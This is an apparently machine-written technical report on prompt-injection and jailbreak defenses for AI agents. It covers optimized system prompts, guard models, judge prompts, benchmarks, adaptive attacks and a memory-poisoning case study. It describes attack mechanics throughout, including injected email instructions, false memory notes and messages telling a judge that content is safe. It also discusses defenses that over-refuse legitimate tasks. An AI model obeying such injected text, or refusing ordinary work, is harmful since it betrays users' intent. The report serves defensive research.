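# Optimized System Prompts and Fine-Tuned Guardrails as Defenses for AI Agents

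## The two kinds of defense and what they must withstand

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read and send email, open files, operate a browser or run code, and it chooses which tool to use at each step. Whoever deploys an agent instructs it through a system prompt, text that comes before every conversation. Agents need a defense against hostile text because they read material written by strangers and hold permissions that attackers want to use.

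Researchers produce such defenses in two main ways. In automated prompt search, a program proposes defensive wording, scores it against a stated objective and revises it. In fine-tuning, engineers train a model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Either method can produce a defense inside the agent or in a separate model that checks the agent's traffic, so people comparing defenses can easily confuse how a defense was made with where it sits.

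### One task, and where an attack gets in

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to read an email from a conference venue and move Thursday's meeting to the time the venue offers. The model first reads the system prompt, which might tell it to manage the worker's mail and calendar and to ask before deleting anything, and then reads the worker's request. It responds with a tool call, a short structured string that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary program code runs the function and adds the result, here the full text of the email, to the model's input. The model then makes another tool call to change the calendar entry. Everything around the model is called the harness, including the prompts, the checks and the code that feeds in text and carries out actions.

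The email's writer can include a prompt injection, an instruction meant for the assistant, such as one to send the week's appointments to an outside address. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the worker's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The assistant can't disregard the email, because it contains the new meeting time.

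Model developers try to train models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks messages by trust, with system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool results last. A model that applied this ranking perfectly would use the meeting time in the venue's email but ignore any instructions there. Current models fall short of that. In 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied whether models can separate their own privileged text from untrusted input. The software developer Simon Willison summed up their answer as bad news: the models cannot do so reliably.

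Attackers already use email in this way. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit in which a crafted message could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data with no action by the user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed, in which the same email carried a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

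In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model do what its developer forbids, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat the intent of the user. Some people use the terms more loosely. Willison (2024) complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Chhabra and colleagues count hostile input from the user as "direct" prompt injection, reserving "indirect" for instructions planted in outside content.

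The narrower usage is worth keeping because jailbreaks and injections call for different checks. A jailbreak usually aims at content that would be harmful no matter who had it, so a filter can look for that content. An injection may request an ordinary action, such as forwarding a calendar, that is an attack only because the request didn't come from the worker.

### Four kinds of defense

Crossing the two questions, how a defense came about and where it sits, gives four cells.

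| | Inside the agent | Beside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt search changes text** | Optimized agent prompt | Prompted judge with an optimized prompt |
| **Training changes weights** | Weight-trained defense | Guard model |

An optimized agent prompt is defensive text that a search program writes for the agent's system prompt, leaving the model unchanged. The defender must be able to edit that prompt and run the agent many times on test cases, which any customer of a commercial model can do. Some searches require more access. For example, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), a defense against jailbreaks, uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and indicate which changes of wording would help. The defender therefore needs a model with open weights during the search, although the result is still text.

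A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows its own prompt to inspect what enters or leaves the agent. In the calendar task, it could read the venue's email before the assistant does, or examine the proposed calendar change before the harness carries it out. Here the search rewrites the judge's prompt and leaves both models' weights unchanged. The defender needs access to a capable model, labeled examples for scoring candidate prompts, and control of the harness, which must route traffic through the judge and act on its verdict.

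A guard model occupies the same position, but engineers have fine-tuned it for the job. It can be very small. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Nasr and colleagues say much of the appeal is that the agent's prompt and weights stay unchanged. Training a guard often takes considerable computing power and data, as *PVDetector* (2026) notes, though a defender can also download one that is already trained. Guards differ in what they examine. Llama Prompt Guard classifies incoming text, while *StepGuard* (2026) places its guard just before a tool runs.

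A weight-trained defense trains the agent's own model to resist injected instructions. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign is widely regarded as the state of the art among defenses that try to keep a model on its task. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, so that it learns to prefer the first. This kind of defense requires the most access because someone must be able to train the agent's model. A business that rents a closed model mostly has to rely on the resistance the vendor has trained into it.

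Published classifications resemble this grid but do not match it exactly. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing defenses against prompt injection, separates prompting from fine-tuning and detection from prevention, and *AgentVisor* (2026) uses a similar division. However, their prompting methods are largely hand-written, and detection and prevention do not correspond exactly to defenses beside and inside the agent. For example, PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected passages and removes them before the agent answers. *PIArena* classifies it as prevention, although it works beside the agent. Program code that forbids certain actions whatever the model outputs belongs in none of the four cells, since it depends on neither a searched prompt nor trained weights.

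The grid is most useful for judging reports that training beats prompting, or the reverse. If a guard model outperforms an optimized agent prompt, the advantage may come from the training or from the position, because a guard has only one narrow question to settle, while the agent has to resist the attack and finish the user's task in the same pass. Comparing a guard model with a prompted judge isolates the effect of the method, as does comparing a weight-trained agent with the same agent under an optimized prompt. A comparison across the diagonal of the grid changes both method and position, so it can't show which one caused the difference.

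### Four measures, none sufficient alone

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defense in place. Both measure the whole system. Missed-attack rate and false-positive rate measure only the guardrail. The first is the share of malicious inputs it lets through, and the second is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. A defense inside the agent does not separately classify each input as malicious or harmless, so only ASR and utility can be compared across all four cells.

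The figures below come from an invented example in which each task involves a single email. In this example, the undefended agent completes 80% of harmless tasks and obeys 40% of the injections that reach it.

| Invented system | ASR | Missed-attack rate | False-positive rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40% | – | – | 80% |
| Agent that refuses everything | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Strict guard | 2% | 5% | 20% | 64% |
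| Lenient guard | 12% | 30% | 2% | 78% |

An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. One detector that Geng and colleagues tested came close to this, holding ASR to about zero while average utility fell to 15%, compared with 74% with no defense. Optimizing a defense can lead to the same problem, because a search or training run scored only on stopping attacks can score well by refusing everything. OpenAI lists this among the known pitfalls of training, noting that models can learn to refuse even benign requests.

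The missed-attack rate is also misleading because it doesn't measure how many missed attacks succeed. The strict guard misses 5% of attacks, but ASR is only 2% because the agent follows just 40% of the injections it sees. This calculation assumes that the missed attacks are no more persuasive than the rest. An attacker who selects messages that both pass the guard and persuade the agent will succeed more than 2% of the time.

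A false-positive rate of 2% does more damage as tasks get longer. If a harmless job requires ten tool results and the guard errs independently on each, the chance that all ten pass is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Nearly a fifth of such jobs would trigger at least one false alarm, and utility would drop from 78% to about 65%. When attacks are rare, most of the emails the guard blocks are harmless. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, ten of them malicious, the lenient guard would catch seven attacks and block about 200 innocent emails.

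### AgentDojo

Many results on agent defenses come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and online banking) with working tools and data that change as the agent acts. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The injected text appears where a third party could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

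Program code decides the outcome by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the environment to see whether the appointment moved or the message was sent. A language model is not used as the judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. Utility is measured both without an attack and under attack. Utility under attack captures a harm that ASR misses, since an injection that fails to achieve its own goal can still derail the agent or trigger a guard that aborts the job, and then the worker's meeting isn't moved.

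Scores from different papers should be compared with care because they are not all based on the same cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, counts more than 900 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. AgentDojo may also overstate the performance of a defense that teaches an agent to ignore every instruction in a tool result. *StepGuard* describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that has longer workflows and includes third-party instructions that help with the user's task. A useful assistant has to handle such instructions, since the venue's email might legitimately ask the worker to confirm the new time by reply.

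### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack comes from a fixed set written without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack changes in response to that defense. The attacker, whether a person or a program, sends a message, observes the result, then revises the message and tries again. In the version that Geng and colleagues built, an attacking model makes its text stealthier if the defense caught it and more forceful if the agent read it but ignored it. This closely resembles automated prompt search with the objective reversed.

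What a defense must withstand depends partly on how much the attacker can observe. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full knowledge of the model, including its weights; the probabilities it assigns to its outputs; and the final outputs alone. They also assume that the attacker has a large computing budget and knows the defense's design, following the old security principle that a protection should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Under these assumptions, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defenses they tested, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

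AgentDojo can host both static and adaptive attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to add adaptive attacks to it, but the attacks supplied with it are fixed, so Geng and colleagues classify its evaluation as static. A result such as "2% ASR on AgentDojo" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. Interpreting an adaptive result also requires knowing the attacker's access and number of attempts, because a failed attack shows only that this particular attacker did not succeed under those conditions.

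### What it means for a defense to last

A durable defense has four properties, and a defense can have any of them without the others. One is that it still works when the attacker adapts to it, which only an adaptive attack can test.

A defense must also withstand new attacks, tasks and models that were not designed to beat it. A guard trained on English emails may have to check a German spreadsheet, and a prompt tuned on one model may be used with its successor. Such cases are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples used in the search or the training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Held-out data, examples kept back from search and training, provide a first check, but they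 reveal little about unfamiliar conditions if they come from the same collection as the other examples.

A defense must also keep working as the agent is maintained. The owner of the calendar assistant will add tools, shorten the system prompt, and adjust the guard's threshold after users complain about blocked mail. Each change may weaken the defense even if it is sensible. Checking for this requires rerunning the original attack and harmless cases after each change, so someone must have kept both sets.

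Finally, someone may omit or remove the defense, by accident or on purpose. A developer can call the model from a new application and leave out the system prompt. A new tool's results can reach the agent without passing through the guard. Resistance trained into the weights comes with the model, so nobody can forget to include it, but someone who holds the weights can train it away, and a deployer can switch to a model that never had it. An ASR measured with the defense in place does not cover any of these cases.

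## Searching for a defensive system prompt

The operator of the calendar assistant could add a line to its system prompt telling it to ignore instructions in emails. The line is quick to write, but finding out whether it works, and whether another wording would work better, takes hundreds of trial runs. In automated prompt search, a program does the trial runs and rewrites the line.

### Setting up the search

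Before the program starts, the deployer chooses a target model, an attack set, a harmless set and a score. The target model is the one whose behavior the prompt has to change, ideally the model that will run in production, though many people search on a cheaper related model.

The attack set contains tasks with planted injections, such as the venue's email with an added instruction to forward the week's appointments. The harmless set contains tasks that the assistant should complete. It is most useful when it includes tasks that resemble attacks, such as answering an email that legitimately asks for a reply or forwarding the calendar at the user's request, because otherwise a prompt that bans all forwarding would appear to work perfectly.

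The program then proposes a wording, runs the agent with it on some attacks and some harmless tasks, scores the outcomes and revises the wording. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Because the top score among many candidates is partly luck, careful experimenters keep three separate sets of examples. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, typically used 100 examples to generate revisions, 150 others to choose among them and another 150 only to report the result. For a defense, the last set should also include kinds of attack that the search never used.

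If *p* is the prompt, *U*(*p*) the utility of the agent under that prompt and *u* the lowest utility the deployer will accept, the goal is to

minimize ASR(*p*) subject to *U*(*p*) ≥ *u*.

Most search programs maximize a single number, so people often average utility with the share of attacks stopped instead of enforcing a utility floor. Suppose the floor is 75%, and one prompt has 78% utility and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, while another has 70% utility and an ASR of zero. The averages are 84 and 85, so the search would pick the second prompt even though its utility is below the floor.

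Another option is to count only cases that are both useful and secure. *SecureForge* (2026), which used prompts found by search to make models write safer code, reports the share of samples that pass their tests and contain no security weakness. The equivalent for an agent is the share of attacked tasks in which it completes the user's job without carrying out the attacker's goal, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

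### RPO: gradients against the worst attack

RPO searches for a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, which the harness adds after the user's message. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, wanted a suffix that would hold up against whichever jailbreak worked best, so they built the attacker into the objective. They used two losses, which are numbers that a search tries to make small:

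- attack loss = −log P(harmful answer | attacked request with suffix)
- safe loss = −log P(refusal | attacked request with suffix)

For each harmful request, the inner problem is to find the attack with the lowest attack loss. The outer problem is to find the suffix with the lowest safe loss on the requests rewritten by those attacks. A suffix that stops two weak jailbreaks but not a strong one therefore does little to lower the safe loss.

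The search ran on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, with 25 harmful requests and three sources of jailbreaks, two automated and one hand-written. Every 50 steps, the program generated new automated attacks with the current suffix in place, then applied to each request the attack with the lowest attack loss. Between those updates, it improved the suffix one token at a time. It used gradients to find 256 promising replacements for a token, tried a random batch of 64 candidates, calculated the exact safe loss for each and kept the best. The search took 500 steps and a few hours.

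Although the search used only Llama-2-7B, the suffix also helped other models. On GPT-4, it cut the ASR of PAIR, in which one language model rewrites requests to another, from 50% to 6%. The benefit was smaller against hand-written jailbreaks on the older Vicuna model, where the suffix cut ASR only from 79% to 70%, while rephrasing the user's request cut it to 15%. On HarmBench, a broader test with four attacks that the search had not used, average ASR fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, letting attackers optimize against the suffix itself raised ASR by at most four percentage points.

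RPO outputs a string of tokens chosen for their effect on the loss, and they need not form readable advice. Zhou and colleagues leave meaningful suffixes to future work and note that RPO does not cover agents. RPO's lasting contribution is its objective of defending against the strongest attack available at each point in the search.

### GEPA: rewriting the prompt from its failures

An RPO search uses only the change in loss from each trial. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also uses the trial's text, including what the agent read, which tool it called and why the outcome counted as wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues designed it as a general way to improve prompts (*GEPA*, 2025). It needs no gradients, so it works on closed models. The loop goes as follows.

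1. The program runs the starting prompt, or seed, on every example in a selection set and records each score.
2. It picks one prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of other examples.
3. A second language model, the reflector, reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, then proposes a revision.
4. The program runs the revision on the same small batch. If the average score has not risen, it discards the revision.
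5. If the score has risen, the program runs the revision on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget is spent, the program returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The second half of the method's name comes from how it chooses a parent prompt in step 2. Suppose the calendar assistant's selection set contains an attack in an email body, an attack in an attachment, a request to move a meeting and a request to confirm by reply. Prompt A fails only on the attachment. Prompt B stops both attacks but refuses to send the reply. Prompt C fails on both the attachment and the reply. The program drops C as a parent because A does at least as well on every case and better on one. It keeps A and B because each succeeds on a case where the other fails. The surviving prompts form the Pareto frontier, and the program draws the next parent from it at random,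 favoring prompts that score best on more examples.

If the program had always revised the single best prompt, it might have discarded B and lost the only wording that dealt with attachments. Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing which prompt to revise, using four tasks and the model Qwen3 8B. Drawing parents from the frontier improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer and 5.1 for keeping a fixed number of top scorers. GEPA can also merge two lineages that contain different improvements, but merging helped one of their models and hurt the other.

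None of those tasks involved defending against injection, so the results support GEPA as a search method but don't show whether it improves security. A defender also has to decide which examples to show the reflector. In tests on five reasoning and instruction-following datasets, Zhou and Cheng found that showing it only failures produced the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but lowered accuracy on one dataset by 3.1 points. An even mix of failures and successes produced an average gain of 7.5 points. For the calendar assistant, "failures" would have to include harmless requests that the agent refused, because successful attacks alone provide no evidence that a rule is too strict.

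### AEGIS: evolving the attacker and the defender together

A GEPA search on a fixed attack set prepares the prompt for existing attacks. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also searches for new ones, alternating between improving the attacks and improving the defensive prompt. The paper applies this method to a language model that grades student essays, where a student may insert text asking for full marks. Its defensive prompt tells a model to detect such text, so it is a prompt for a judge rather than an agent's own system prompt, but the alternating search could be used for either.

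Each cycle begins with the attacker. A language model reads cases where the current attacks failed, suggests improvements in words and edits the attacks accordingly. The program ranks the results by how often they escape detection and how far they raise the grade, and keeps the strongest. It then freezes the best attack while the defender's prompt goes through the same process. Both sides draw on a store of earlier suggestions, so that the language model does not keep proposing the same edit. The score for the defender is

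0.5 × true-positive rate + 0.5 × true-negative rate,

where the true-positive rate is the share of attacks detected and the true-negative rate is the share of honest essays passed.

Liu and colleagues ran eight cycles on 50 machine-written essays, then tested the resulting prompt on 143 manipulated and 100 honest essays from a university course. It detected 84% of the attacks and passed 89% of the honest essays, compared with 64% and 91% for a hand-written prompt. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the hand-written prompt, which derives from earlier work on the same course, where the manipulated essays had already escaped detection.

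The first version of the prompt told the model in general terms to look for content that did not fit the task. It caught 8% of attacks and passed 99% of honest essays. The last version lists indirect appeals, conditional statements and positively framed requests, and tells the model to report an attack whenever the intent is ambiguous. These changes in wording explain why both rates changed. Liu and colleagues also searched for a prompt using a fixed set of attacks, and the resulting prompt did worse on new ones.

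### A worked case: protecting an assistant's memory

Some assistants save short notes about the user and consult them in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., May 2026) described an attack in which text hidden in a document causes the assistant to save a false note. The note might record that the user prefers a certain brand, or wants exported files sent to an outside address. The false note can influence the assistant long after the conversation about the document has ended.

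The researchers paired documents with false notes to make 700 test cases. In 500, the note concerned preferences, beliefs or personal details that would affect later conversations, and in the other 200 it concerned actions an agent might take. With no defense, their main attack planted the conversational notes in 64.2% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% on GPT-5.5, in assistants where the model operates the memory tool itself.

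The GEPA search started from a few hand-written rules at the end of the system prompt. These required the model to treat instructions in outside content as data, to leave memory unchanged unless the user confirmed the information, and to refuse embedded requests to change memory. The search ran on two inexpensive models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reflector.

For every attack that got through, the reflector received the injected text, the note that the assistant saved and the current rules. For every legitimate save that the assistant blocked, the reflector received the user's request. It was instructed to write general rules and not to copy phrases from the attacks. Each case scored one or zero, and the program reduced the total for prompts over 1,200 characters, up to a maximum reduction of 15% at 2,200.

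The first stage used an early, weaker version of the attack. The training set had 18 attacks and 6 legitimate saves. The selection set had 8 attacks and 4 legitimate saves, each run on both models, for 24 evaluations. The hand-written rules got 11 of the 24 right. The best prompt found within a budget of 240 evaluations got about 22 right and scored 0.826 after the length penalty.

In the second stage, the researchers started from that prompt and switched to their main attack. They enlarged the training set to 40 attacks and 10 legitimate saves, and built a new selection set of 10 attacks and 2 saves, again run on both models. The starting prompt, which had scored 22 of 24 in the first stage, scored only 6 of 24 on the new set. The researchers tried 13 candidates over 492 evaluations and found one that got all 24 right. It was 1,974 characters long, so the length penalty took off 11.6% and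 left it with a score of 0.884.

The final prompt tells the model to separate each message into uploaded content and the words the user typed, and to save something only if the user asks for it in the typed words. It also describes what the injected requests usually look like. The prompt tells the model to say nothing about the injection and carry on with the user's question, so a user whose document contains an attack gets no warning, a side effect that the score did not measure.

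As a last check before the main experiments, the researchers tested the prompt on 100 held-out attack cases, using a version of the attack tuned with defenses in place. On GPT-5.4, a stronger relative of one of the search models, the share of cases in which the assistant saved a note fell from 86% under the hand-written rules to 1%. On Kimi-K2.5, it fell from 94% to 38%. Both models still carried out all 60 direct requests to remember something. Kimi-K2.5 was one of the search models and had made no errors in the final selection round, so searching on the production model did not guarantee a prompt that would stop the attack there.

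### Hand-written and optimized prompts on six models

The main experiment covered six models current in the spring of 2026. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of the 500 conversational cases in which the main attack planted its note. The second is the same percentage for the attack that the researchers had adapted to defenses. The last column adds to the hand-written rules a hand-written measure in which the harness encloses each document in markers labeling it untrusted and follows it with a reminder.

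| Model | Hand-written rules | Optimized prompt | Hand-written rules plus markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

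For DeepSeek under the adapted attack, Pulipaka and colleagues give 25.2% in their table of results and 21.8% in their text.

The search greatly reduced the main attack's success rate on four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, where it fell from 94.6% to 1.2%. On Gemini, the hand-written rules already stopped every attack, so the search could not improve on them. Adapting the attack undid much of the benefit on Kimi-K2.6, where the rate rose back to 64.6%, and some of it on DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. Success rates for the notes aimed at agent actions followed the same pattern at lower levels, rising from 2.5% to 37.5% on Kimi-K2.6 and from 2.0% to 7.0% on GPT-5.5.

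Searched text did not always beat human text under the adapted attack, shown in the last column. The hand-written rules with markers did better than the optimized prompt on Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, and worse on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The markers change how the harness presents a document, which no wording in the system prompt can do. Someone choosing a defense for one model would learn more from that model's row than from an average of all six. The experiment did not test a search that started from the markers and rules together.

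The adapted figures may understate what an attacker could do. The researchers tuned the attack on a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rather than on the six models in the table. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the adapted attack did worse against the hand-written rules than the original, which suggests that tuning on a stand-in doesn't always carry over to other models. An attacker with access to the assistant itself could keep revising the attack against the exact prompt in use.

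These percentages measure how often poisoned notes were written to memory, as judged by a language model that compared each saved note with the attacker's intended one. A note does harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it. Without a defense, Kimi-K2.6 stored the conversational notes in 99% of the cases that the researchers followed up with a question on a related subject. It retrieved 94.9% of those notes and used 73.4% of the ones it retrieved, so the full attack succeeded in 69% of cases. When the later question was on an unrelated subject, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure the full attack with the optimized prompt in place, but if the same retrieval and use rates applied to the 64.6% of notes that got past it, about 45% of attacks would affect a related conversation.

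They checked for lost utility only by sending each model 70 direct requests to remember something, with no document attached. Under the optimized prompt, the models called the memory tool every time except once, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt therefore doesn't disable memory altogether, but many real requests involve a document, as when a user uploads a lease and asks the assistant to remember the renewal date. The optimized prompt should allow this, since the user typed the request. A model might still refuse because the date comes from the document, and this test would not have detected such refusals.

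### How a search goes wrong

RPO's safe loss depends only on the probability of refusing harmful requests, so a suffix that made the model refuse everything would fully satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues saw no needless refusals, however, and suggest that the suffix only strengthened an existing tendency to reject plainly harmful requests. The suffix did slightly lower scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna. Liu and colleagues also tried revising their detection prompt using only missed attacks, and found no clear additional loss on honest essays.

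So a one-sided score doesn't always lead to refusal. But someone defending an agent has less reason to count on this than Zhou and colleagues did, because the model doesn't already tend to avoid ordinary actions such as forwarding a calendar.

Including harmless cases helps only if they count for enough of the score. In the second stage of the memory search, 20 of the 24 evaluations were attacks. A useless prompt that forbade all memory writing would have got those 20 right and scored 83% before any length penalty. In the first stage, the same prompt would have got 16 right, more than the hand-written rules did. The search did not settle on such a prompt.

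*HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for spotting invented citations. It avoids the problem by averaging accuracy on bad items and accuracy on good ones, regardless of how many there are of each, so a prompt that blocks everything scores 50%. A utility floor is stricter and would exclude that prompt.

A search can also overfit its prompt to the examples it uses. In the memory case, the clearest sign is the drop from 22 correct to 6 when the attack changed between stages. The reflector was told to write general rules, but its rules still depended on the attack it had been shown. Small selection sets make overfitting harder to detect. A prompt that fails 12% of the time would pass 24 independent evaluations in a row about once in twenty tries, and these 24 were not independent, because they were 12 cases, each run on two models. Outside security, a search can make the prompt worse.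 In *MAGE* (2026), a GEPA prompt developed from 30 training examples scored 34.0% on unseen questions, compared with 62.4% for its seed prompt.

A prompt can also become fitted to the target model. Liu and colleagues tested the detection prompt that caught 84% of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, unchanged, on other models. It caught 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash but 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. A business that searches for a prompt on one model and then switches to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection, even if it keeps the same prompt.

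Finally, a search may fail to improve the prompt, or may find an improvement that another run wouldn't match. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which GEPA used about 8,000 evaluations without finding a revision that beat the original prompt, and returned that prompt unchanged. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a GEPA run raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, but the researchers note that one run doesn't show that another would do as well. The same caution applies to the memory prompt, which came from a single two-stage search. A deployer with the budget should run the search several times and compare the resulting prompts on attacks that none of the runs used.

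## Optimizing and certifying the prompt of a separate judge

An operator can tune the prompt of a separate judge instead of the agent's own prompt. The judge is a general-purpose model whose prompt sets out a policy and the permitted answers, often just BLOCK and ALLOW, and the harness sends it each text to inspect. With a different prompt, the same model can check the agent's replies for leaked passwords. Each inspection requires an extra model call, but the operator doesn't have to train anything. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), general models with detailed judge prompts outperformed detectors trained for the task. Since the prompt is the operator's main control over the judge, the operator needs a way to choose its wording and to estimate how many attacks the judge will miss.

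### PromptArmor: a hand-written judge

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a handwritten prompt for the judge. Suppose the calendar assistant opens the venue's email, which contains the new meeting time and a planted request to forward the week's appointments. Before the assistant reads the email, the harness has the judge decide whether it contains an injection and, if so, copy out the injected words. Ordinary code then finds those words in the email and deletes them. Language models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy, so the code looks for the same words in the same order with any characters between them. The assistant receives the rest of the email, including the meeting time, and can finish the job. But if the judge copies out only half of the injection, the other half reaches the assistant.

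Shi and colleagues tested four judges on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They used four styles of attack and counted a case as a failed defense if any style succeeded.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Missed-attack rate | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
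| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

With the three newer judges, utility under attack rose above the undefended level, because the agent could carry on with the user's task once the injection was gone.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection", and with no definition in its prompt it missed 60% of injections and flagged almost no clean text. Adding a definition reduced missed injections to 16%, but the model then flagged 11% of clean text, and utility under attack fell from 70% to 51%. Accuracy also depended on model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean text. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

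The false-positive rates are low partly because of the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environments in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks rarely contain harmless instructions from third parties, which a judge might wrongly delete.

### Why a model open to injection can still detect one

In that experiment, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 55% of cases as an undefended agent, but missed about one injection in 800 as a judge. The agent reads an email to find out what to do next, so it can mistake an injected instruction for part of its task. The judge is prompted to classify the same email and can't change a calendar or send a message. Shi and colleagues add that injections tend to stand out because they read like instructions, have a malicious aim or don't fit the user's task.

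GPT-4.1's familiarity with the test attacks could also explain the result. To check whether it had memorized them, the researchers gave it the beginning of each AgentDojo text and compared its continuation with the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close matches, so the model had probably not memorized the benchmark. It may still have learned the usual phrasing of such attacks, as He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AttriGuard*.

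A judge is also vulnerable to injection, because it follows instructions and an attacker can address it directly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 attacks and added a short note to each, telling the judge that the content was safe. The judge, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model, missed 71% of the attacks without the note and 81% with it. Adding the note led the judge to miss 31 attacks it had previously caught, but also to catch 10 it had previously missed.

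### Setting a limit on missed attacks

An operator whose detector outputs a score can trade missed attacks against false alarms by moving the cutoff. Many hosted models don't expose such a score, and the operator sees only the verdict. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, therefore use the prompt itself as the control. Let *M*(*p*) be the probability that the judge allows an attack under prompt *p*, and *H*(*p*) the probability that it allows a harmless text. The operator chooses a limit α, and the goal is to

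maximize *H*(*p*) subject to *M*(*p*) ≤ α.

The searches in the previous section had a similar goal but set a minimum on utility. Here the operator sets a limit on *M*(*p*) and wants assurance that it will hold on new attacks. Measuring *M*(*p*) exactly would require every attack the judge will ever face, but a sample of attacks can support a certificate that *M*(*p*) is at most α. The procedure that issues the certificate has at most a probability δ of certifying any prompt that breaks this limit.

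Jawad and colleagues split their labeled examples into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. Their two methods, CPS and CRISP, differ in whether the prompt search can use any information from the certification examples.

### CPS: write the prompts, then certify

CPS (Certified Prompt Search) works as follows.

1. The program draws 20 random samples from the training examples and runs GEPA, the search method from the previous section, on each. This produces 20 candidate prompts.
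2. It runs the judge with each candidate on the *m* certification attacks and counts the misses, *k*.
3. It calculates an upper bound on each candidate's missed-attack rate.
4. It keeps the candidates whose bound is no higher than α.
5. From those, it returns the one that allows the most harmless certification examples. If no candidate qualifies, it returns nothing.

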